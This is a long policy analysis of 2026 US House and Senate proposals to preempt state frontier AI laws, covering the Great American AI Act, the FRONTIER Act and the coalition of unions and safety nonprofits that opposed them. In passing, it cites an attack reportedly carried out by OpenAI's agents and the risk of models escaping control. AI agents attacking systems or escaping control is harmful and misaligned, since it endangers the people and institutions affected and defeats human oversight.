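When the attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to leave state laws alone, the leading bipartisan bill in the House was written to displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its main sponsors, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, offered an exchange that the 2025 moratorium had lacked, in which states would lose some power over AI developers and developers would take on federal safety duties. They released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4 and introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. On November 19, just over two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released revised provisions that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

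Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill preempting state AI laws, according to Arnold and Bullock. Trahan wrote that she joined him because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, also backed the draft from the start.

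### The June draft

Much of the Great American AI Act covered subjects that had little to do with frontier models: AI teaching in schools, labor statistics, cybersecurity and research. It would also have made employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Its frontier model provisions drew heavily on state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in danger.

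Both deadlines came from California. The first is five times as long as New York and Illinois allow.

The draft went further than any state on outside review. It would have required large developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The verifier would have checked whether a developer had followed its own framework, as an Illinois auditor does, and also judged whether the framework was good enough. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the center, which currently receives $15 million. It also protected employees who report violations of federal AI law.

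Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation. State attorneys general could enforce the rules alongside the U.S. attorney general. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says this is so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

In return, a state could not pass, keep or enforce a law that "specifically regulates the development of an AI model", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The ban would not have covered generally applicable laws, common law claims such as product liability, or rules on the deployment or use of AI. It would have expired after three years, which Trahan's office presented as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject.

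Her office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, which were the best known, and "preempt" two others from California, AB 2013 and part of SB 942. AB 2013 requires summaries of training data, and the affected part of SB 942 requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. Both words mean that federal law would override the state law. The draft had close federal substitutes for the three frontier laws, but it offered only voluntary standards for watermarks, and small developers covered by AB 2013 would no longer have had to report on their training data.

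It was unclear which state laws the word "development" covered. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* described the clause as covering state laws on frontier models, while Trahan's office also included AB 2013, which applies to developers of any size. The Future of Privacy Forum also thought it was unclear whether the clause covered laws that mix development with deployment, such as a chatbot rule that requires a company to change how it trains its model.

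### Who rejected it

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity" of the challenge, in a statement quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). That suggests the commission wanted stronger federal rules. The three Democrats behind the draft also wanted federal rules, so House Democrats were split mainly over what to concede in exchange for them and when.

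In June 2026, Democrats stood to give up more under the bill than its text alone suggests. A Trump appointee at the Commerce Department would have licensed the verifiers and written the detailed rules, while states run by Democrats would have lost laws they had just passed. Shared enforcement partly addressed that concern, but a state attorney general can enforce a federal rule only as it is written. Democrats who expected to win the House in November also had reason to wait.

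Much of the criticism was aimed at Trahan herself. Roll Call reported that her willingness to preempt state laws had drawn "significant pushback" before the draft appeared, and opponents ran an advertising campaign in Massachusetts.

Republicans objected for two nearly opposite reasons. Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The White House wanted preemption but had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary program for developers to share certain models with the government before release. Obernolte could not satisfy both Roy and the White House by weakening either the safety duties or preemption.

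The sponsors replied that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". This was a good practical argument, since neither party could pass a law in the Senate without the other. Jung (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, made the same point in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. On June 9 Trahan told reporters that she was open to changes but that something had to happen that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers still doubted the draft would get out of committee.

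### The FRONTIER Act

Over the next seven weeks the sponsors dropped the sections on education, workers and research, and rewrote the rest. They introduced the revised bill a week after Hugging Face reported the attack later traced to OpenAI's agents.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| "Large" developers | More than $500 million in revenue | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
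| "Very large" developers | No such group | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers |
| Audit of compliance with the framework | Large developers | Large developers, every year |
| Outside check on whether safeguards are adequate | Large developers | Very large developers, at least every six months |
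| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Maximum civil fine | $1 million per violation per day | Same; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Enforcers | U.S. and state attorneys general | Same, but only the U.S. attorney general for emergency orders |
| State laws displaced | Laws aimed at the development of AI models | "New" duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
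| Sunset | Three years | None |

The full text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) generally takes the strictest version of each state duty. Its 72-hour deadline matches those of New York and Illinois. Its annual audit requirement closely follows the Illinois act, including the ban on tying the auditor's fee to the result. It also borrows the requirement that privately held developers name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, and raises the fine for failing to file from Illinois's $1,000 a day to $10,000. Illinois residents would have lost little if these rules had replaced the state's, provided a federal official enforced them as firmly as the state would.

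The bill's emergency power, which had no counterpart in the state laws, allowed the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on new findings. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill made this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. Developers would have gained some protection from improvised federal orders as well as from state law.

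### What the July clause would have displaced

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act replaced the broad term "development" with a list. No state could "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting.

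The savings clauses covered:

- generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers;
- rules on those who deploy or use AI, provided they put no substantive duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models;
- laws protecting minors from harms caused by AI, including rules on self-harm content and parental controls;
- rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

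The word "new" makes the July clause ambiguous. The June draft plainly barred states from keeping laws they already had. The July clause could cover only duties created after Congress acts, which would leave the three existing frontier laws in force. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, describes the clause as a bar on states "passing new laws". "New" could also mean any duty beyond those in the federal act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) points to a third reading, since it lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The words "or enforce" support the sponsors' reading, because they would add little if the clause covered only future laws. But a judge who relies on the text more than on a summary could still rule against the sponsors. Congress could avoid a lawsuit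 over the question by deleting "new".

The preemption clause would have taken away states' power on the day the bill became law, while large developers would have had at least a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and until then a developer might have had no working system to report to, state or federal. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill overall, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

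Preemption also reached more companies than the federal duties did. Suppose a frontier model developer has annual revenue of $600 million and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. It meets the $500 million revenue threshold in all three state laws but not the $1 billion spending threshold in the federal bill. It would have had to publish reports on new models and report incidents, but neither the federal bill nor any state could have required it to write a safety framework or undergo an audit. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would have had to write a framework and undergo an audit, though it does not face the heaviest state duties today.

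The mismatch was wider still for smaller models, because the federal duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while Section 9 covered developers of any "AI model". A state could not have required the developer of a small biology model to disclose its risks, even though Gavin Newsom had raised the danger of small, specialized models when he vetoed SB 1047. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so over time the federal duties could have applied to fewer companies while the bill displaced just as much state law.

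The clause may have been narrower in one respect than its sponsors intended. It barred states from requiring outside approval before a model's release but did not mention direct bans on releasing a dangerous model, which SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act both contained. A state could therefore have been able to ban a model's release even after losing the power to demand a risk report. Developers would have argued that such a ban conflicted with the Secretary's emergency powers, and a court might have agreed.

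State attorneys general would have kept a limited role in enforcement. If the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have stopped, and it could have resumed only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration could therefore have protected a company from a state's case by filing its own and accepting a lenient settlement.

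The text also seemed to provide little for the federal office that would replace state regulators. The LessWrong post noted that a single line in the definitions created the Under Secretary, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive the reports. The June draft's funding of $100 million a year had been dropped.

### Why the clause narrowed, and why that was not enough

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because its preemption clause would have kept states from passing even light rules on transparency and evaluation. After the sponsors narrowed the clause, the group called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Trahan's office said the sponsors had worked with the group to address its concerns, and that the new clause covered only the catastrophic risks the federal rules dealt with.

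Other specialists were impressed by the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had doubted the legal force of Trump's executive order, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought passing it would be a "pretty heavy lift". His praise comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that includes only supporters. Even so, several people quoted there asked for changes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53, said "important issues remain". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

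The sponsors emphasized different benefits to different audiences. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", and the Republican sponsors, in their summary, presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Trahan promoted the bill as the strongest frontier safety legislation yet introduced. These claims were compatible if the federal rules were strict and displaced state rules.

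Dropping the sunset made the bargain harder to judge. The June draft would have taken a wide range of powers from states for three years, while the July bill would take a narrower range indefinitely. Companies planning years ahead may prefer narrower preemption that lasts to broader preemption that expires. States would lose their main reason to expect Congress to update the rules, which Trahan's office had said the sunset was meant to encourage. The sponsors' summary of the July bill does not explain the change.

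The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both lead sponsors sit, and to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September, and Congress then left to campaign without taking up AI. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The election changed whose support Trahan needs. In July she needed Republican leaders to bring the bill to a vote, and she could offer them preemption in return. From January Democrats will run the committees and decide which bills reach a vote, so the Democrats who rejected the June draft will matter more than Republicans such as Roy. A federal floor would displace only state rules that are weaker than federal law. This answers the objection that federal rules would replace stronger state ones, and it comes close to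 what the attorneys general demanded in September.

But a floor gives Republicans much less reason to vote for the bill, because companies would take on the federal duties without the single standard meant to make them acceptable. The November version is therefore easier to pass in the House and harder to pass in the Senate, where Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate. Trump could also veto it. Trahan may regard the floor as an opening offer and plan to concede a partial ceiling later.

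Two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, have outlined a competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Like Obernolte and Trahan's bill, it has sponsors from both parties, but they have agreed only on an outline, which is easier than agreeing on the text of a statute. Many of Obernolte and Trahan's difficulties came from their choice of words such as "development" and "new", and Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy will face the same choices when they turn their outline into a bill.

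### Four state rules under the three texts

The table shows how the change from June to November would affect four state requirements: California's published safety framework, the Illinois audit, California's training-data summary and a companion-chatbot rule like Connecticut's. The last column uses the ordinary meaning of a floor and assumes the federal duties stay as they were in July.

| State rule | June draft | July bill | November floor |
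|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety framework (SB 53) | Displaced for three years | Displaced, unless "new" spares existing laws | Stands where it is stricter |
| Illinois's annual audit (SB 315) | Displaced for three years | Displaced, with the same doubt | Stands where it is stricter |
| California's training-data summary (AB 2013) | Displaced for three years | Probably stands | Stands |
| Connecticut-style chatbot rule | Probably stands; doubtful if it requires retraining | Stands | Stands |

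The June draft displaced California's framework rule because that rule clearly regulates development. The July clause lists "frameworks" among the subjects states may not regulate. If federal law set only a floor, the federal rule would probably be stricter for most companies covered by both, because a federal official would set the minimum contents of a framework, while California lets each developer decide what to write. California's rule would then matter mainly for companies that only the state covers, such as the hypothetical developer with $600 million in annual revenue.

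The effect on the Illinois audit requirement is similar, except that Illinois already accepts an equivalent federal standard if it includes independent audits. The July bill includes them, so the state could recognize the federal audit and spare developers a second one even if Congress preempted no state laws.

California's requirement that developers publish a training-data summary shows how much the clause narrowed. In June, Trahan's office listed it among the laws the draft would displace. The July text barred states from regulating disclosure of how a company trains a model only if the disclosure related to catastrophic risks. California requires a general description of the data, so its law should survive. A developer could argue that dangerous biological data in a training set bears on catastrophic risk, but that argument would be weak against a law that covers every generative AI system,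 including image generators. None of the savings clauses would protect the law, because it targets developers, so its survival depends entirely on how a court reads the list of subjects closed to states.

Connecticut's rule on minors requires both parental tools and safeguards programmed into the chatbot. The parental tools are part of how a company offers its product, which the June draft left to the states. The duty to program safeguards is harder to classify, since a company might meet it by adding a filter or by retraining the model. The July bill removes most of the doubt. It lists self-harm content and parental controls among the protections for minors that states may require, and unlike its exception for deployment, its exception for these protections doesn't exclude duties on developers.

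### Who would decide which law is stricter

A federal floor requires someone to determine whether state or federal law is stricter. This is easy for deadlines but harder for audits. Illinois requires audits of developers with high revenue and modest AI spending, which the July bill would exempt, while the bill would require audits of developers that spend heavily and earn little, which Illinois exempts. The bill would also have a verifier judge whether the largest developers' safeguards work. Since each measure is stricter for some developers, comparing them as a whole would not clearly show which is stricter.

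If the statute doesn't say who decides whether federal law protects the public better than a state rule, judges will decide. A developer would refuse to comply with the state rule and argue in court that the federal law is more protective. Courts in different states could disagree, and the industry would then face conflicting rulings as well as differing state laws.

Congress could instead let a federal agency decide which state laws survive, as it did for telephone billing and real estate settlement. The natural choice would be the Under Secretary whom the July bill created, but the Secretary of Commerce would appoint that official. The decision would therefore rest with the Trump administration, which has spent a year attacking state AI laws, until January 2029. House Democrats are unlikely to accept that after insisting on a floor.

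A better solution would compare the laws one duty and one company at a time, and let a state rule stand unless a developer could not obey both it and the federal rule. The Illinois audit requirement would then apply to any company that the federal one did not cover, and no official would have to rank the two laws. Companies would dislike this because it would leave almost every state rule on frontier AI in force.

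## Unions and AI safety nonprofits as opponents of preemption

In spring 2026, labor unions and AI safety nonprofits together asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling". The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) made this demand on behalf of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and three nonprofits that work on the dangers of advanced AI: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Trahan moved toward their demand when she proposed a federal floor in November 2026.

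Unions and safety nonprofits then fought the June House draft. The draft would have left largely intact state laws on how employers may use AI, which make up most of the state laws that unions want. It would have displaced the frontier laws that safety nonprofits helped to pass, which govern how developers manage the risks of their models.

### The campaign against Trahan's draft

ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and several other groups began the campaign in May, before the draft was public, with a petition asking Trahan not to sponsor a preemption bill. At its launch, the petition had more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters, a small number in a state of about seven million people, according to Encode's *Coalition of civil society, tech policy, and voter engagement groups*. Trahan was a natural target. She was a leading House Democrat on AI regulation, and progressives in her state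 were already criticizing her, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

On June 1, three days before the draft came out, ARI began advertising in her district. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, the ads urged constituents to call her and sign the petition. One ad, as described by MASSterList, a newsletter on Massachusetts politics, plays a mournful "Amazing Grace" while showing headlines about a chatbot that led a boy to kill himself and another that may have advised a school gunman.

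The ad was misleading about what the draft would do. States could still have regulated how companies offer chatbots to children, and parents could still have sued. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, was more careful in the Boston Globe, conceding that the draft "does not ban every state AI law". None of the headlines that MASSterList listed concerned biological weapons or models that escape control, the risks that frontier laws address. ARI probably judged that voters would care more about chatbots and children.

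Unions rejected the draft as soon as it appeared. In the American Federation of Teachers' (AFT) *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of AFT and the flight attendants' union responded "Hard no" and said they were echoing the AFL-CIO. On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to drop the preemption clause. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort with ARI's help, according to the Office of Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

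Two days later, more than 100 organizations sent Congress the letter in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They called the ban on state rules the heart of the proposal and wrote, "The rest is wrapping." The signers included large unions of public employees, service workers and communications workers, and one safety nonprofit, the Alliance for Secure AI. ARI, Encode and the Future of Life Institute did not sign.

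The campaign's effect is unclear. Trahan moved toward her critics' position when she narrowed the clause in July and again when she turned to a floor in November. But her office credited talks with Public Knowledge for the July change, and the Democrats' midterm victory explains the November change at least as well as the ads do.

### What unions want states to keep

Unions had opposed preemption for a year by then. In June 2025 the AFL-CIO (2025) and more than 30 other labor organizations asked the Senate to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. They wrote that secret algorithms set nurses' schedules and patient assignments, that employers monitor warehouse workers even in bathrooms, that generative AI takes performers' work and likenesses, and that hiring software can put whole groups of applicants at a disadvantage. With Congress failing to act, they wrote, the states were "our last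 line of defense".

When Blackburn and Cruz cut the proposed moratorium from ten years to five, the AFL-CIO (2025) called their version "dangerously worse than the original". In November 2025, during the fight over the defense bill, the AFL-CIO (2025) asked House members to oppose "any federal preemption provisions". Its president, Liz Shuler, argued that states needed their authority because the federal government was failing to set meaningful rules. A strong federal law would weaken that argument. The spring 2026 letter addressed this with a request that states keep the right to go further than even a strong federal law.

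The Teamsters, who represent 1.3 million workers and do not belong to the AFL-CIO, have a particular interest in driverless vehicles. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wrote in 2025 that the moratorium "extinguishes local control", according to The Dallas Express. In *Testimony of Cole Scandaglia* (2026), a Teamsters official told a Senate subcommittee that driving trucks and delivery vehicles is the most common job for American men without a college degree. He asked Congress for binding safety rules that would not simply let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. He did not discuss preemption, but the union had already said that federal rules on driverless vehicles should not displace state ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teamsters Say States Should Have Role in Autonomous Truck Policy* (2023).

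The Teamsters use their influence in state legislatures mostly to block bills. In 2026 they helped defeat bills to allow driverless vehicles in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that such bills had stalled in at least eight states. A federal law that allowed driverless trucks everywhere would end the union's ability to block them state by state, even if the law set strict safety standards.

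Performers' unions are the most open to a federal law. In the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO's *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025), eleven of them defended state laws against deepfakes, arguing that no equivalent federal protection existed. They also said they would support federal legislation that brought "predictability and uniformity".

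One of the eleven, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, went further after the White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* reports that the union "strongly supports" the framework, even though it would bar states from regulating AI development. The union liked the framework's call for a federal law against unauthorized digital copies of people. It wants Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which it expects to preserve state protections such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. If the act does preserve them, actors would gain a national rule and give up very little.

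State labor federations want states to remain free to pass new workplace laws. In Sacramento in early 2026, Shuler and union leaders from California, Nevada, North Carolina, Georgia and Iowa called for state action, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*. The California federation had the most advanced bill.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

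In March 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have regulated how employers use automated systems to hire, promote, discipline and dismiss people, and required them to tell workers about such systems in advance. Newsom vetoed it in October. HR Dive quoted his complaint that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill did not deal directly with misuse and that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover part of the subject.

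McNerney introduced another bill in 2026, SB 947, which concentrates on discipline and dismissal. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators narrowed it further as it moved through the two chambers. They removed workers' right to sue, dropped "deactivation" (cutting off a gig worker's access to an app), and replaced "worker" with "employee" throughout. Early versions entitled a worker to a copy of the past year's data used in a decision, while the final version requires only a description of the data.

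The bill passed the Assembly by 53 to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person check the decision against other relevant information and must tell the employee in writing that it used the system.

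Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes three other workplace laws that Newsom signed the same day. Employers must now say in a mass layoff notice when AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. They may not use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, and they generally may not use surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and the layoff law because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 947 with the Teamsters, praised the package as the strongest in the country.

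SB 947 is still a modest law. The penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 1,000 people would owe $500,000 if each dismissal counted once. Only the labor commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. A union contract can explicitly waive its protections, so unions can trade them for something their members value more. That suits the Teamsters, who testified in the Senate that a collective bargaining agreement is workers' most powerful tool for dealing with new technology.

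The bill's history helps explain why unions fought the 2025 moratorium so hard. Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, a month before the AFL-CIO wrote to the House, so the federation was defending the chance to try again as much as any law already in force. The ten-year ban that the House passed would have kept California from enforcing SB 947 until 2035. The June 2026 draft threatened SB 947 much less, because the bill regulates employers that use AI and the draft left such rules to the states.

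### Whether the building trades differ

Construction unions gain directly from the AI boom. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reported a union official's estimate that data centers account for at least 40 percent of members' working hours in the Columbus, Ohio, area. For one electricians' local around Washington, D.C., the figure was at least half. Building trades unions have opposed a proposed Maine moratorium on data centers, an Illinois proposal to make the centers supply their own energy, and an attempt to end a tax exemption in Virginia.

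Unions disagree about AI mainly over data center construction. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to halt new data centers until it has protected workers from AI. National Nurses United has endorsed his plan, while the electricians' union urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby against any such ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The AFL-CIO agreed at its June convention to demand that companies build data centers with union labor and pay their share of energy and water costs. Chrissy Lynch, who heads the AFL-CIO's Massachusetts federation and supports state rules on AI at work, also opposes a moratorium on data centers, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

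Several building trades unions joined the rest of labor in opposing preemption in 2025. The unions of electricians, ironworkers, boilermakers, painters and elevator constructors signed the June letter against the moratorium. Their umbrella group, North America's Building Trades Unions, which has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft, did not sign it.

A construction union can fight a state limit on data centers and still want the state to regulate automated firing. Trump's December 2025 order directed his advisers to leave most state rules on data center infrastructure alone, so preemption on those terms would not remove the state limits that construction unions dislike. That could change if Congress combined preemption with easier permits. The White House framework covered both, and a bill modeled on it might persuade these unions to stay neutral.

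### What the safety nonprofits would accept

The safety nonprofits all want federal regulation, but they differ over what states should give up to get it.

ARI was the strongest public critic of the June draft. Carson called it a "generational mistake" to restrict state lawmakers and said Trahan had "many paths" to federal safeguards that would leave state protections in place. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause, ARI in July described the new bill as an improvement that still needed critical changes.

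Encode had more at stake than most because it had sponsored California's SB 53. It helped run the Massachusetts petition and signed the spring letter calling for a federal floor. Its response to the July bill was milder. Nathan Calvin warned that important issues remained, but his warning appeared in a collection of favorable comments. The Future of Life Institute signed the spring letter after the other groups had sent it.

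The Alliance for Secure AI would accept preemption in principle. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call. Two weeks later the group signed the Demand Progress letter, which set a stricter condition by saying Congress should not preempt state laws until it offers "far stronger protections" than those laws in each area affected.

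The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024, signed neither that letter nor the one in the spring.

| Group | Main concern in this fight | Position on preemption |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | How employers use AI | Wants a federal floor |
| Teamsters | Driverless vehicles and automated management | Want federal rules on driverless vehicles that leave state rules in force |
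| SAG-AFTRA | Digital copies of performers | Supports a federal law that it expects to preserve state protections |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | State power to respond to new harms | Wants a floor; called July's narrower clause an improvement |
| Encode | Frontier laws and child safety | Wants a floor; raised unresolved issues in July |
| Future of Life Institute | Severe risks from advanced AI | Wants a floor |
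| Alliance for Secure AI | Catastrophic risk and loss of control | Would accept it if federal law protects at least as much as it displaces |

These statements set a general level of protection without specifying details such as who must undergo an audit or how fast a developer must report an incident. The Demand Progress letter comes closest to naming a missing duty. Its signers complained that nothing in the June draft would force a developer to build a safe product or withhold a dangerous one. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the three state frontier laws. Legislators in California and New York dropped their bans on releasing dangerous models before those laws were final.

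On frontier risk alone, the June draft arguably passed Steinhauser's test on outside review, where it went further than any state, but failed it on the incident-reporting deadline. The July bill shortened that deadline and added emergency powers, so it went a long way toward meeting the nonprofits' demands on frontier risk.

### The argument that states are a backstop

The main argument unions and safety nonprofits share is that states act when Congress does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its statement on the June draft that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled. Online privacy supports the point, since several states have broad privacy laws and Congress has yet to pass one.

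State authority matters most as a backstop when something unexpected happens. Hugging Face reported the attack by OpenAI's agents six weeks after the June draft appeared. If Congress had already enacted that draft, no state could have imposed new duties on developers in response until the clause expired three years later. Only federal officials could have done so, and Trump said in September that the government already had all the power it needed.

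The sponsors replied that frontier AI safety is a national matter. Trahan's office said the standards for audits, transparency and whistleblowers "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". This is persuasive as a case for federal rules, because a weapon built with a model's help could harm people anywhere in the country, and Illinois cannot read classified intelligence or negotiate with China.

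But it doesn't follow that states have to stop regulating. A developer can already comply with the California, New York and Illinois laws together, and could comply with a federal one as well. Supporters of preemption need to show either that state rules would interfere with federal ones or that Congress will not pass federal rules without preemption. There is little evidence so far for the first claim. The second is a judgment about how Congress would vote, and it is the better argument because any bill needs Republican support in the Senate.

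The June draft preserved part of the backstop by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. That would have helped if federal officials failed to enforce an existing rule, but not if Congress had overlooked a danger, since the states would have lost the power to write their own rule.

### Where the alliance could split

A preemption clause limited to rules on AI development strains the alliance between unions and safety nonprofits. It would override state frontier AI laws, which the nonprofits regard as their main achievement in the states, but leave in place the workplace laws that unions sponsor.

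The Demand Progress letter argued that preemption also threatened unions and everyone else. It said that a company can often stop a model from doing something harmful only by training it differently, so almost any rule on what AI may do can become a rule on "development". It cited AB 1064, a California bill to keep companies from offering systems that pose certain risks to children. Critics of the bill said that complying would force companies to change how they trained their models.

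The argument is strong for chatbots and for models that could help build a weapon, but much weaker for the workplace. An employer can obey SB 947 by having a manager review each dismissal, without changing the software. It can disclose that AI caused a layoff without knowing how the developer trained the model. Driverless vehicles fall in between. Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky require self-driving systems to be able to obey traffic laws and stop safely if they fail. A company might have to retrain its system to comply, but the states impose that requirement as a condition for putting the vehicle on the road.

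Unions have more reason to worry about the letter's other warning, that a company can challenge a state law even with a weak case and an attorney general with a small budget may give up. SB 947 would be vulnerable to this because a state has little reason to spend years in court over $500 penalties. Congress could reduce the risk by naming workplace laws in a savings clause, as the July bill did for laws that protect minors.

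The sponsors' June draft offered unions a national rule on disclosing AI layoffs, much like the one California adopted in September, but unions rejected the draft. The July bill left that rule out, so it had strict duties for frontier developers and almost nothing for workers. ARI and Encode responded by requesting changes, which suggests that a federal law on frontier AI could win over at least some safety nonprofits without the AFL-CIO's support.

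If safety nonprofits accepted a separate deal on frontier models, unions might not help them in the next fight. The AFL-CIO represents nearly 15 million workers and has more influence with Democrats than any safety nonprofit. Unions and nonprofits have already worked together against preemption. In December 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published a letter in which teachers and transport workers opposed preemption in the defense bill because of algorithmic firing, port automation and driverless vehicles. Unions could also oppose a separate deal, because Congress would find it easier to override state AI laws again after doing so once.

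Unions could also break from the coalition. SAG-AFTRA has already praised a White House framework that would end the state frontier AI laws, because the framework also promised protection for performers. Congress could divide the unions by combining a ban on state rules for AI development with the likeness protections that actors want.

A federal floor, which states could exceed, would keep the unions and safety nonprofits allied, since both have asked for one. But if Republican senators insist on a ceiling, which states could not exceed, the sponsors will have to choose between the two groups, and the safety nonprofits would probably be easier to satisfy. Strict frontier rules apply to only a few developers, some of which already support such laws. Unions want rules that would bind employers throughout the economy, and the businesses that fought SB 947 in California would fight those rules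 in Congress too.

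## The Senate negotiations of September 2026

In September 2026 Majority Leader John Thune, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, who had promoted the 2025 moratorium, were negotiating a Senate bill to put safety duties on frontier developers and stop states from enforcing some of their own laws. Obernolte and Trahan had offered a similar exchange in the House. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and the senators had not published a bill. That day Cruz blocked a Democratic alternative, and President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies.

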